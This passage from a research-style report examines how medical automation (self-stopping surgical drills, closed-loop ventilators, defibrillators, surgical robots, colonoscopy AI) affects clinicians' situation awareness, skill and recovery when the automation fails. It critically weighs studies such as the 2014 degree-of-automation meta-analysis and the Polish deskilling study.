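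The questions also had weaknesses. The interruption came at the same step on both days, and the sinus was in the same unusual position, so participants could prepare on the second day. The interruption also came before the most difficult step, exposing the facial nerve, when the system stopped the drill especially often. None of the questions were about the system, such as why it had last stopped the drill.

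### Misreading the machine

Many of the stops occurred because the camera could no longer detect the drill and the system switched it off as a precaution, not because a nerve or vein was nearby. The participant had to look up from the microscope and study the navigation screen to find out why the drill had stopped.

These false stops may have led participants to leave infected bone behind. Luz, Manzey and colleagues (2012), in *Einfluss einer Navigated Control-Unterstützung auf die Qualität des Operationsergebnisses*, compared laser measurements of the drilled bones with the one that an experienced surgeon had picked as the best. For each bone, they calculated two volumes:

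excess = volume drilled − volume shared with the best bone

shortfall = volume of the best bone's cavity − volume shared with it

Participants drilled away an average of 1,793 cubic millimetres too much without the system and 464 with it. But they left 449 cubic millimetres of infected tissue without the system and 688 with it. Luz and colleagues suspect that some participants mistook a false stop for the edge of the safe region and stopped drilling too soon. If so, they had lost awareness of the machine, which the SAGAT questions did not cover, and a real patient might have needed a second operation.

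Luz and colleagues consider the system beneficial overall because it reduced the excess by 1,329 cubic millimetres and increased the shortfall by only 239. This assumes that both errors do equal harm per cubic millimetre, but harm depends on where the error is. Drilling slightly too far can cut the facial nerve, and leaving a small infected pocket can restart the disease. The best bone was also drilled with the system. Other bones drilled inside the same computer-set limits would tend to resemble it, which may have exaggerated the system's advantage.

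### Learning with the system and operating without it

Surgeons who learn with such a system might never learn to protect the nerve themselves. The German group tested this with 21 medical students. Each student performed a mastoidectomy by hand, practised it five times, then performed it by hand again. Ten practised by hand and 11 with the system. The researchers warned the students about false stops beforehand.

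Both groups improved, with no significant difference between their gains. Three students injured a protected structure before training, and nobody did afterwards. On average, students named 6.7 of the seven steps correctly, up from 5.6, and answered 2.0 of the three anatomy questions correctly, up from 1.1. Their estimates of the remaining time were off by 2.2 minutes, down from 11.2. Only their judgement of distances did not improve.

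This is reassuring, but the final test was rather easy. The sinus was back in its usual place and nobody in either group injured anything, so the injury count couldn't show which group was better at avoiding injuries. Testing them on a bone with the sinus in an unusual place might have shown a difference. There was also weak evidence in the quality ratings that the groups improved by different amounts (p < 0.10), and a study of 21 people could easily miss a real difference.

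The researchers suggest that the stops worked like training wheels, blocking wrong moves while the students learned to find their way and decide where to drill. The students could also see the bone directly and compare it with the screen. In keyhole surgery, where surgeons find it harder to orient themselves, trainees might rely on the system more and learn less.

### Whether false stops were to blame

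The German group attributed most of the system's drawbacks to its current design rather than to the principle of navigated control. False stops explain the frustration well, and they explain some of the lost time because each one interrupted the drilling.

The system also slowed experienced surgeons. Luz and colleagues report that seven of them took 34 minutes with it and 23 without. They were much faster than the novices, but the system lengthened their operations by almost the same proportion (48% compared with 56%). The surgeons did better work with the system and showed less physical strain, though they felt their workload was higher. Luz and colleagues did not report reduced awareness, but a study of seven people would probably have detected only a very large reduction.

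The group's proposal to replace the stop with a warning signal or a slower drill weakens the argument about design. A better camera would be a change of design, but a system that only warns no longer automates the action, because the surgeon has to stop the drill. If the drawbacks disappear after a switch to warnings, the automation itself may have caused them.

The group later ran a similar study with 18 surgeons, who operated with navigated control, with a less automated system that only gave information about distance, and with neither. The distance system had the same benefits for safety and physical strain as navigated control, and it slowed surgeons less, added less to their workload and reduced their awareness less. This favours leaving the action to the surgeon, but it doesn't show whether surgeons were more aware with the distance system because they had to stop the drill themselves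 or because nothing kept interrupting them. To find out, researchers could compare the distance system with a stopping system whose camera never lost track of the drill.

Luz, Strauss and Manzey (2017) found a similar pattern in their literature review, *Impact of image-guided surgery on surgeons' performance*. Systems that only inform seem to help surgeons navigate, shorten operations and lower surgeons' reported workload. Systems that intervene also make operations safer, but they can make them longer and raise the reported workload.

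### What 213 surgeons reported

Older, less automated navigation systems only show a position. The surgeon holds a pointer to a spot inside the patient, and a screen shows that spot on the scan. Bahner-Heyne, Roettger and colleagues, in *Automation in Surgery*, surveyed 213 surgeons from 94 German hospitals who used such systems. On average, the surgeons rated all three levels of their situation awareness higher with navigation than without it. They reported less effort and stress but more mental demand and time pressure, so their overall workload stayed about the same.

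Pointer systems may improve awareness and navigated control may reduce it, but a survey and a SAGAT score can't show this. The survey relied on self-ratings, which usually don't match SAGAT scores because people can't report what they have failed to notice. The surgeons could also count what they read on the screen as part of their awareness, whereas the novices had to turn away and answer from memory.

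The people and the operations also differed. The survey went to experienced surgeons who had chosen to use navigation, or at least had got used to it, while the novices were performing an operation they had only just learned. Pointer systems are popular in keyhole surgery of the sinuses, where the view is poor and seeing a position on a scan is especially useful. For a fair comparison, the same surgeons would have to do the same operation with each system, rate themselves, and answer questions about the patient.

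In the survey, 42 surgeons (about 20%) admitted that they did not check the system again during long operations after setting it up, and seven did not even check it before a critical step. Fifteen said they would follow the system if it contradicted their own judgement. These numbers may be too low, since people tend to under-report bad habits. Bahner-Heyne and colleagues recommend making the checks compulsory.

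The surgeons did not expect navigation to erode their own skills, but thought it could stop novices from developing theirs. The training experiment found no clear sign of this, though with a different system and after only five practice operations.

### How a ventilator controls itself

Closed-loop control adjusts treatment continuously, whereas the drill's safety stop acts only in response to a mistake. One closed-loop system is INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on Hamilton Medical's ventilators, which push air into the lungs of patients who can't breathe well enough alone.

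The ventilator first estimates oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen, using a sensor on the skin. Another sensor measures the carbon dioxide in the air at the end of each breath. The ventilator also measures airway pressure and detects whether the patient is trying to breathe.

The ventilator compares these readings with target ranges that depend on the lung condition staff select. According to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a clinician's review of a large trial, the targets for normal lungs are a saturation of 92–96% and a carbon dioxide pressure of 35–45 mmHg. The saturation target is higher for patients with a brain injury, and the carbon dioxide target is higher for patients whose carbon dioxide is always high. If staff select the wrong condition, the ventilator will work correctly but aim for the wrong range.

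The ventilator adjusts the carbon dioxide level by changing the size and rate of the breaths. If 150 ml of each breath only fills the windpipe and other airways, where no gas exchange takes place, 14 breaths of 500 ml bring in (500 − 150) × 14 = 4,900 ml of useful air a minute. With breaths of 300 ml, the patient would need about 33 a minute to get the same amount. Small breaths waste work on air that gets no further than the airways, and large ones stretch the lungs, so the ventilator uses formulas to find the combination of size and rate that takes the least work.

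To raise the saturation, the ventilator increases the share of oxygen in the air or the pressure that remains in the lungs after each breath (PEEP), which keeps the air sacs from collapsing. *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, the plan for a trial after heart surgery, limits PEEP to between 5 and 12 cm of water and the oxygen share to between 30% and 100%.

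Staff can override the settings at any time. The ventilator also gradually reduces its support so that the patient does more of the breathing. It can then run a test of about 30 minutes in which the patient does most of the work. If the patient fails, the ventilator restores the earlier support and records what happened. Staff still decide whether to remove the breathing tube.

The automatic test can keep a patient safe but leave the staff less aware of the patient's condition. A nurse who runs the test by hand sees the patient tire. If the patient fails a test that the ventilator runs overnight, the ventilator restores the support and the patient is no worse off, but the staff learn about the failure only if somebody reads the record. They need to know because a failed test suggests that the patient will need the ventilator for longer.

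### A steady reading in a worsening patient

*Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation* describes how the ventilator keeps changing the oxygen and PEEP to hold the saturation within its range. The better it does this, the less the saturation reveals about the lungs. In a simplified form:

saturation = starting value − effect of the disease + effect of the extra support

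As long as the extra support offsets the disease, oxygen saturation stays at its starting value however sick the lungs become, and their worsening is visible only in the amount of support.

The table follows an invented patient whose pneumonia gets worse overnight. Doctors often judge how well the lungs are working by dividing the oxygen pressure in the arteries by the share of oxygen in the inhaled air. A healthy person's result is above 400, while a result of 100 or less suggests severe lung failure. In this example, the patient's arterial oxygen pressure stays at 70 mmHg.

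| Time | Saturation | Oxygen share | PEEP (cm of water) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | 94% | 35% | 5 | 200 |
| 01:00 | 94% | 50% | 8 | 140 |
| 04:00 | 94% | 70% | 10 | 100 |
| 06:00 | 94% | 100% | 12 | 70 |

A nurse who watches only the saturation sees a stable patient all night. At six o'clock both settings reach their limits, and any further decline will lower the saturation immediately. The nurse then has to take over a patient who has been getting worse for eight hours and whose ventilator cannot deliver any more oxygen. A nurse who had turned up the oxygen by hand would have known by one o'clock that something was wrong.

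Manual control can hide a decline too. If three nurses on successive shifts each raise the oxygen a little, none of them may notice the total change. The patient may also be short of oxygen for longer while waiting for a nurse to adjust the settings, so switching off the controller is a poor solution. A better one would be an alarm that sounds when oxygen support has risen by a certain amount, even if saturation is normal.

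An automatic insulin pump can hide an infection in the same way, by giving more insulin as the infection raises blood sugar. These examples are inferred from how controllers work, so they don't show how often staff miss a patient's decline in practice.

### Trials of closed-loop ventilation

The largest recent test is the ACTiVE trial, reported in *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026). In seven Dutch and Swiss intensive care units, researchers randomly assigned adults who had just gone onto a ventilator to INTELLiVENT-ASV or to ordinary ventilation under a strict protocol. They analysed 1,201 patients, and the main outcome was the number of days, out of 28, that a patient was alive and off the ventilator.

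The median was 16.7 days with closed-loop control and 16.3 days with ordinary ventilation, not a significant difference. Deaths within 28 days were also similar, at 37.2% and 36.5%. Fewer patients had severely low oxygen with closed-loop control (16.0% compared with 21.1%), but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Closed-loop control kept patients' breathing closer to the recommended ranges, although only 13% of patients had enough data to judge this.

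An analysis that pooled 51 smaller trials is more favourable, finding that automated systems shortened ventilation by about 24% compared with weaning by staff, with little or no effect on deaths. The two results may differ because staff in ACTiVE's ordinary group checked at least three times a day whether patients could manage with less support. Constant checking by a ventilator adds less to this routine than it would in a busy unit where staff check when they can.

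ACTiVE's main and secondary outcomes covered patients and their ventilation, not what nurses and doctors knew. The trial is therefore good evidence that the mode is about as safe as careful manual control, but it can't show whether staff noticed when a patient needed more support or how well they took over. The 2026 scoping review found no systematic evaluation of out-of-the-loop problems among clinicians, which suggests that the gap extends beyond this trial, though the review dealt with AI and may not have covered ventilators. The Bottom Line suggests that closed-loop ventilation could reduce the need for intensive input from staff and calls for research on workload. If hospitals responded by giving each nurse more patients, the effect on awareness would matter more than it did in the trial.

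A simulator study could measure awareness fairly easily. The simulated patient would develop a collapsed lung while the controller held oxygen saturation steady. Researchers would then hide the screens and ask the nurse how much oxygen the patient was getting, how that had changed and what might explain the change. Afterwards, they could switch off the controller and time the nurse's response.

### The implanted defibrillator

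An implanted defibrillator usually acts when no clinician is in a position to be aware of what is happening, such as when the patient is asleep at home. The device monitors the heartbeat through a wire in or near the heart. If the heart's rhythm meets criteria that a doctor has programmed, the device tries to stop that rhythm with a burst of rapid pacing or a shock. It does this without waiting for approval because a heart in ventricular fibrillation pumps almost no blood, and the patient can die within minutes.

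Such a device can hardly reduce a clinician's situation awareness during the emergency, since the clinician would know nothing without it either. Before an emergency, the clinician programming the device has to foresee which rhythms the patient is likely to have, including harmless fast ones that it could misclassify as lethal. Afterwards, the clinician has to find out from the device's recordings what it did and whether it was right.

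Even here, successful treatment can hide deterioration. Patients generally notice a shock, but they may not feel a burst of pacing. If the device stops one dangerous rhythm in January and six in March, the patient may feel well, and the doctor will have to check the recordings to learn that the heart has become less stable.

### Surgical robots in 2026

Most surgical robots are still at the lowest of five levels of autonomy, where the surgeon keeps control. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classified 49 robots. Four were at the second level, where a robot can carry out a preprogrammed task. Three were at the third, where a robot can also draw up a plan for the individual patient, and none were higher.

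The three most autonomous robots cut bone for joint replacements, take samples from the prostate and harvest hair follicles for transplants. The bone-cutting robot, TSolution One, mills the bone by itself while the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor. The surgeon approves the plan beforehand but then works like the nurse beside a self-adjusting ventilator, and could lose track of what is happening in much the same way. One difference is that bone keeps its shape during the operation, unlike the lungs of a patient with pneumonia.

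Little had apparently changed by September 2026, when Prat, Francos and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI* that no commercial system had reached the fourth or fifth level. They put about 6% of robots at the third level, the same share as in the 2024 count, so the figure is probably old rather than from a new survey.

Prat and colleagues also assign the first level of autonomy to robots that keep instruments out of forbidden zones. The drill that stops near the facial nerve would therefore count among the least autonomous surgical robots, although it takes over part of the action and its users may have known less about the anatomy. The scale mostly reflects how much a robot plans and does on its own, so a low level does not guarantee that the surgeon still knows where the nerve is or why the drill has stopped.

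## Whether more automation means less awareness and worse recovery when it fails or is removed

Many human factors researchers hold that more automation improves routine work but makes people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over when the machine fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. They expect the most harm once machines choose actions instead of only analysing information. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation), give the example of a system that helps surgeons find their way inside the body. A highly automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate than a less automated one while it works, but their performance should suffer more if it fails.

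The main evidence is the 2014 analysis that pooled 18 experiments, none of them on practising clinicians. The best-known clinical evidence is about a different situation, in which doctors who have worked with AI do examinations with it switched off.

### How the researchers pooled 18 experiments

The researchers looked for experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation, in fields such as aviation and process control. Few reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated, with manual work at the bottom. They then ranked the same conditions by outcome, treating two as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

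Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. It compares the conditions two at a time and counts how many pairs fall in the same order on both rankings. When no two conditions have the same degree of automation, the formula is:

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(all pairs × pairs that differ in outcome)

Suppose nurses control blood pressure with three infusion systems. They do best with the most automated one, and the other two don't differ significantly. In two of the three pairs of systems, nurses do better with the more automated one, and the third pair is tied, so tau is 2 / √(3 × 2), or 0.82. A tau of 1 would mean that control improved with every step up in automation, and −1 that it got worse with every step.

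The average tau was +0.51 for routine performance across 16 studies and −0.29 for situation awareness across 11. It was −0.34 across nine studies for return-to-manual performance, which is how well people did the task after the machine broke down completely.

These averages show the direction of the effects but not their size, so −0.34 does not mean people performed 34% worse. A trivial difference counts fully if it is statistically significant, and a large one counts as a tie if the study was too small to confirm it. Each study also has the same weight, however many people took part.

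The awareness result is the weakest of the three. Awareness fell with more automation in five studies, rose in two and showed no relation to it in four. The average relation was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.049), and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

The researchers also combined very different measures of awareness: SAGAT scores, self-ratings, and errors such as following wrong advice from the machine. Inferring lost awareness from errors is circular and can make awareness and performance look more closely linked than they are.

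The best degree of automation depends on how often the machine fails, so even a well-established trade-off wouldn't show which degree is best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a more automated pump keeps a patient's blood pressure in range for six minutes longer per shift than a less automated one when it works, and 60 minutes less when it fails. On average, the more automated pump does better if it fails in fewer than one shift in 11. But an unbroken hour of low pressure may do far more harm than ten spells of six minutes, and the pump would then have to fail even less often.

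### When the machine starts choosing actions

The researchers then examined why some experiments showed a stronger trade-off than others. Participants' expertise, the number of tasks they did at once and the design of the display made no clear difference, though 18 studies are too few to rule these out. Whether the automation analysed information or selected an action did seem to matter. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance.

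They compared the better understanding people gain from choosing an action themselves to the generation effect in memory research, in which people remember words better when they produce them than when they only read them.

However, of the six experiments, only those by Reichenbach and colleagues and Manzey and colleagues provided data on both awareness and recovery. Cummings and Mitchell provided data on awareness but not recovery. Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues provided data on neither.

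| Experiment | Routine performance | Return to manual | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury (1990) | +0.71 | No data | No data |
| Sarter and Schroeder (2001) | +1.00 | No data | No data |
| Cummings and Mitchell (2007) | 0 | No data | 0 |
| Rovira and colleagues (2007) | +0.84 | No data | No data |
| Reichenbach and colleagues (2011) | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Manzey and colleagues (2012) | +0.91 | −0.82 | −0.71 |

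The striking figure of −0.90 therefore rests on two experiments. The same three people ran both of them, and two of the three also worked on the pooled analysis. (The routine figures in the table average +0.74 rather than +0.68, and it is not clear why.)

The pooled analysis gave no separate average for awareness at the boundary. The three values in the table average −0.24, a figure calculated for this report. That is no stronger than the overall figure of −0.29 or the −0.32 average for the eight awareness studies that didn't cross the boundary. The published data therefore don't show that people lose more awareness when a machine starts choosing actions.

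The studies do suggest that people recover worse with more automation. But the two boundary experiments also account for much of this overall effect, since the seven other studies of return-to-manual performance have an average effect of only −0.17. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, recovery got worse with more automation while awareness did not change significantly. The awareness measure may have missed a real loss, or people may have recovered badly for another reason, such as having had less practice at choosing actions.

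### Students and nuclear operators

*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) objects that the pooled results come mainly from students doing tasks they could learn in a few hours. Only four of the 18 studies used anyone else: two used military personnel, one air traffic controllers and one airline pilots. Three of the four measured awareness, and none found that it changed with the degree of automation. The only one of the four that measured return-to-manual performance found no effect either.

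These null results are weak evidence. One of the studies had six participants and another had three in each condition, so both could easily have missed a real loss. Jamieson and Skraaning do show that the analysis contains almost no evidence, either way, about professionals doing their own jobs.

They also doubt that complex systems can be ranked by degree of automation. Several airlines wrote policies based on a fixed ranking of automation levels, then dropped them because pilots combine autopilot features in ways that don't fit a ranking. The same difficulty may arise in intensive care, where a nurse might use a ventilator that adjusts itself alongside a pump that doesn't.

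Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested eight licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through procedures by hand and with three degrees of computer support. In each scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to stop the plant losing coolant. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, but workload and how well crews handled the failure did not change significantly.

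Wickens and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the pooled analysis, replied that this was not a proper test. They pointed out that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, and that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. They also noted that the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

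Their most damaging criticism is of the awareness measure. After each scenario, the operators rated how important plant readings had been, and the researchers compared the ratings with experts' judgements. But an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, just as a nurse can rate blood pressure as very important without knowing the patient's. The higher scores may therefore reflect knowledge of the plant rather than awareness of its current state.

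Wickens and colleagues also objected that the valve had failed, not the computer support. This objection is less convincing, at least for medicine. Suppose a drip comes out of a patient's vein while an automatic pump is giving noradrenaline. The blood pressure falls and the pump keeps raising the dose, as designed, but none of the drug reaches the patient. The nurse has to notice this and take over, whether or not it counts as a pump failure.

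In their rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their doubts about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work. They added data from two more scenarios to improve their chance of detecting an effect, and again found no significant difference in response time or performance. They also objected to what they saw as a double standard, because the pooled analysis had accepted indirect measures of awareness.

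Defenders of the lumberjack effect also cite 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, 58% of which they attribute to pilots who were out of the loop or had poor awareness. These cases suggest that experienced professionals can lose awareness too. But like the German incident reports from anaesthesia, they include no comparison with uneventful operation, so they can't show whether more automation makes the problem more common.

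### What newer research adds

No newer synthesis has repeated the 2014 analysis with clinicians. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and found a moderate association between better awareness and better performance. This supports the idea that awareness matters, but it doesn't show that automation reduces awareness or performance.

Johnson, in *Teaming with Technology*, pooled studies of adaptive automation, which changes the division of work between person and machine as the situation changes. Adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. One possible reason is that people who regularly get part of the task back stay in practice. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled studies of where drivers look and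 what else they do while a car partly drives itself. These studies bear more on drivers' attention than on their recovery.

More automation does not always make disruptions harder to manage. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues compared levels of automation in a complex control environment. At the highest level, participants reported the lowest workload in both normal and disrupted periods, and performance varied least between them. But a disruption isn't necessarily a failure of the automation, so the lumberjack effect could still apply when the automation itself fails.

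One proposed remedy is to make the machine's behaviour easier to see. For example, a ventilator that adjusts itself could prominently display a graph of how much oxygen it has been giving. Slides hosted by NASA present the lumberjack argument and suggest that this can reduce the harm by supporting awareness. The 2014 analysis found no sign that better displays helped, but it included few studies that could have shown a benefit.

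### What might carry over to clinicians

Clinicians differ from the students in these experiments in ways that could make the effect weaker or stronger. An experienced anaesthetist who has lost track of a patient's condition may need only a few seconds at the monitor to catch up, while a student who learned the task that morning may not know where to look. But the anaesthetist has more skill to lose, and may use the same machine for years instead of hours.

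Failures are also rarer in hospitals than in experiments, where participants often meet several in one session and expect more after the first. People tend to be worst at detecting the first failure. If a hospital's machine fails once in two years, each one is effectively a first failure, so the experiments may underestimate how badly clinicians would respond.

The kind of failure also matters. The pooled analysis measured return-to-manual performance after a complete breakdown, when people can tell that they have to take over, as a nurse can when a ventilator shuts down with an alarm. But when software silently misses a tumour, nothing prompts the radiologist to take over. This second problem is automation bias, and a result about breakdowns can't show how large it is.

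The boundary between analysis and action is also different in medicine. The laboratory researchers counted a diagnosis as analysis, so their recovery result applies most directly to machines that choose or carry out treatment. The closest clinical test is the experiment with the self-stopping drill, in which novices may have known less about the patient's anatomy when the system was on.

### Polish colonoscopies after AI arrived

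In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas and other growths. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres then switched the software on for some days and off for others. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction,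 to give doctors time to get used to the software.

The detection rate in unassisted examinations fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

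Another change between the two periods was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 before the introduction to 1,382 after it, including those done with AI. Patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching, and didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

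The result is harder to interpret because the detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI before the software arrived. The doctors may have got so much worse that the software only partly made up for it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rate with and without AI.

Budzyń and colleagues favour the first reading. They point out that trials comparing colonoscopy with and without AI often use the same doctors for both, so the trials exaggerate AI's benefit if exposure to it makes those doctors worse without it. In the Polish data, the software appears to add 3.0 percentage points compared with examinations without it in the same months, but appears to have no useful effect compared with the earlier period. Even the 3.0 points could be due to chance, since a rough 95% confidence interval runs from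 −1.5 to +7.5.

The size of the fall also varied a lot between centres. The post-introduction rates in this table come from subtracting the earlier counts from each centre's published total.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, without assistance | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

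Rates fell most at centres 1 and 3, where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since a centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three. Regression could explain the larger falls at these two centres, but it could explain the overall fall only if the four centres together had also had an unusually good start.

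A similar pattern appears among the doctors. The five women's combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which was not significant. These figures don't establish that AI affects women more, because there were only five women and they started from a much higher rate.

The fall may also have been mostly in less dangerous growths. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas per examination in both periods (0.062 before and 0.063 after). But advanced adenomas were rare, so the study could have missed a moderate change.

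Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes an outside expert, clinical AI professor Venet Osmani, who warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. In a reply to letters about their study, three of the researchers called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials. Their caution seems right. The fall is large enough to take seriously, but a before-and-after comparison across a change in national screening can't establish its cause.

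### Three years at a Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline. Their hospital installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers followed 53 doctors from January 2021 to December 2023 and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them done with the software, after matching the two groups of patients by their characteristics.

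They tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that shows whether a doctor is doing better or worse than a target. In a simple version with a target of 25%, each examination in which the doctor finds an adenoma adds 0.75, and each examination in which the doctor finds none subtracts 0.25. A doctor who finds adenomas in exactly 25 of 100 patients ends at zero, and one who finds them in 30 ends at +5. If a doctor were losing skill, the total would level off and then fall.

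Doctors who had detected adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived continued to improve in examinations without it, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

This is reassuring, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Experience or better training might have improved performance over the same period, which could have hidden a harmful effect of the software. The study also covered only one hospital, and the research team included developers of the software. It left out examinations by novices, who may be most at risk.

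The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) reports that, in the same data, doctors found both adenomas of 6 mm or more and invasive cancers significantly more often without the software than with it. The detection rate for invasive cancer was more than twice as high without the software. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors from dangerous growths by flagging trivial ones.

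It seems unlikely that experienced doctors would overlook half of all invasive cancers because of marks on a screen. Instead, more patients with cancer may have gone to the rooms without the software, despite the matching. If so, the groups were less alike than they seemed, which weakens the comparison between them. This matters less for the main finding, which concerns how detection without the software changed over time.

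*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, contrasts it with the Polish study and mistakenly says that the Polish decline occurred especially among less experienced doctors. The Polish study included only very experienced doctors. Timing might explain why the two studies' results differ. The Polish study covered a few months after the software arrived, and doctors may do worse at first and then adapt. The Japanese study may have missed an early decline that later improvement offset.

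In both studies, doctors still did about half of their examinations without AI, so they got a lot of practice working without it. Neither study can show what happens to doctors who use AI almost all the time and then lose it. Many doctors now use AI that often. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports a 2026 survey of 124 doctors in the American veterans' health system. About three quarters used the software in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

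### Lost skill and lost awareness

Neither colonoscopy study measured situation awareness, and a fall in detection is not good evidence that doctors had lost it. A doctor who does a colonoscopy without AI starts with a new patient, holds the instrument throughout and knows that the software is off, so the doctor never has to take over from a machine in the middle of a case. If the Polish doctors did get worse, they lost something that lasts from one patient to the next, such as a skill or habit, rather than awareness of a particular case.

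Skill is what a person can do, such as recognising a flat adenoma or setting a ventilator by hand, and it usually fades over months or years without practice. Awareness is what a person knows about the present situation. It can be lost in a few minutes of inattention and regained with one careful look.

A nurse who takes over a ventilator after it has raised a patient's oxygen all night might respond slowly because they don't know that the oxygen has gone up. A clear display of the trend would help with this lack of awareness. It wouldn't help much if the nurse knows about the increase but is out of practice, having not set a ventilator by hand for two years. A researcher who only timed the response couldn't tell whether awareness or skill was the problem.

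The Polish result may not be a loss of skill either. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the ordinary passage of time is unlikely to explain the fall, because such experienced doctors' skills would hardly change within a few months. The same argument makes it less likely that AI had eroded their skills so quickly. The 734 examinations with AI in the study come to about 39 per doctor, compared with more than 2,000 over each doctor's career. (They probably did others that the study didn't count.)

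A change in effort seems more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. In a letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the bowel wall when AI was on. They take this to mean that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. If that habit persisted when the software was off, doctors would miss more adenomas even if they could recognise them as well as before. But the experiment recorded eye movements with AI on, so it doesn't show that the habit persists.

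In another letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe its findings more favourably, as skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on software to spot growths may practise spotting less and pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this isn't harmful in itself, as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. The Polish study has no data on whether doctors became better at anything else.

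Researchers could separate these possibilities by testing the same doctors in several ways:

| What the doctor has lost | What a test without AI would show | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The doctor looks straight at an adenoma, tries hard and still doesn't recognise it | Practice with feedback |
| Search effort | The doctor looks at less of the bowel in routine work but does well when told that it is a test | Feedback on routine work |
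| Awareness of the current patient | The doctor can't say which parts of the bowel they have already inspected | Going back to look again, or a display of what the camera has covered |

The experiments with the self-stopping drill are weak evidence that automation can reduce awareness without reducing skill. Students who trained with the drill did about as well as the others when they later took an easy test of drilling by hand.

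The distinction also affects what hospitals should do. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. Such practice should preserve skill, but it would do little for a nurse who lost track of a patient overnight. A nurse can be good at setting a ventilator by hand and still not know what the automatic one has been doing.

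Trainees raise a different problem, because they may never develop the skill that experienced doctors could lose. An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that trainees could come to depend on AI, which would hide gaps in their ability until it was taken away. A trainee who always works with AI could have a good detection rate throughout training, so the hospital would have no reason to suspect a problem. Comparing performance before and after AI was introduced, as the Polish researchers did, wouldn't reveal it either, because the trainee would never have worked without AI. To find these gaps, trainees would have to do some examinations without AI, ideally with an experienced doctor checking what they missed.
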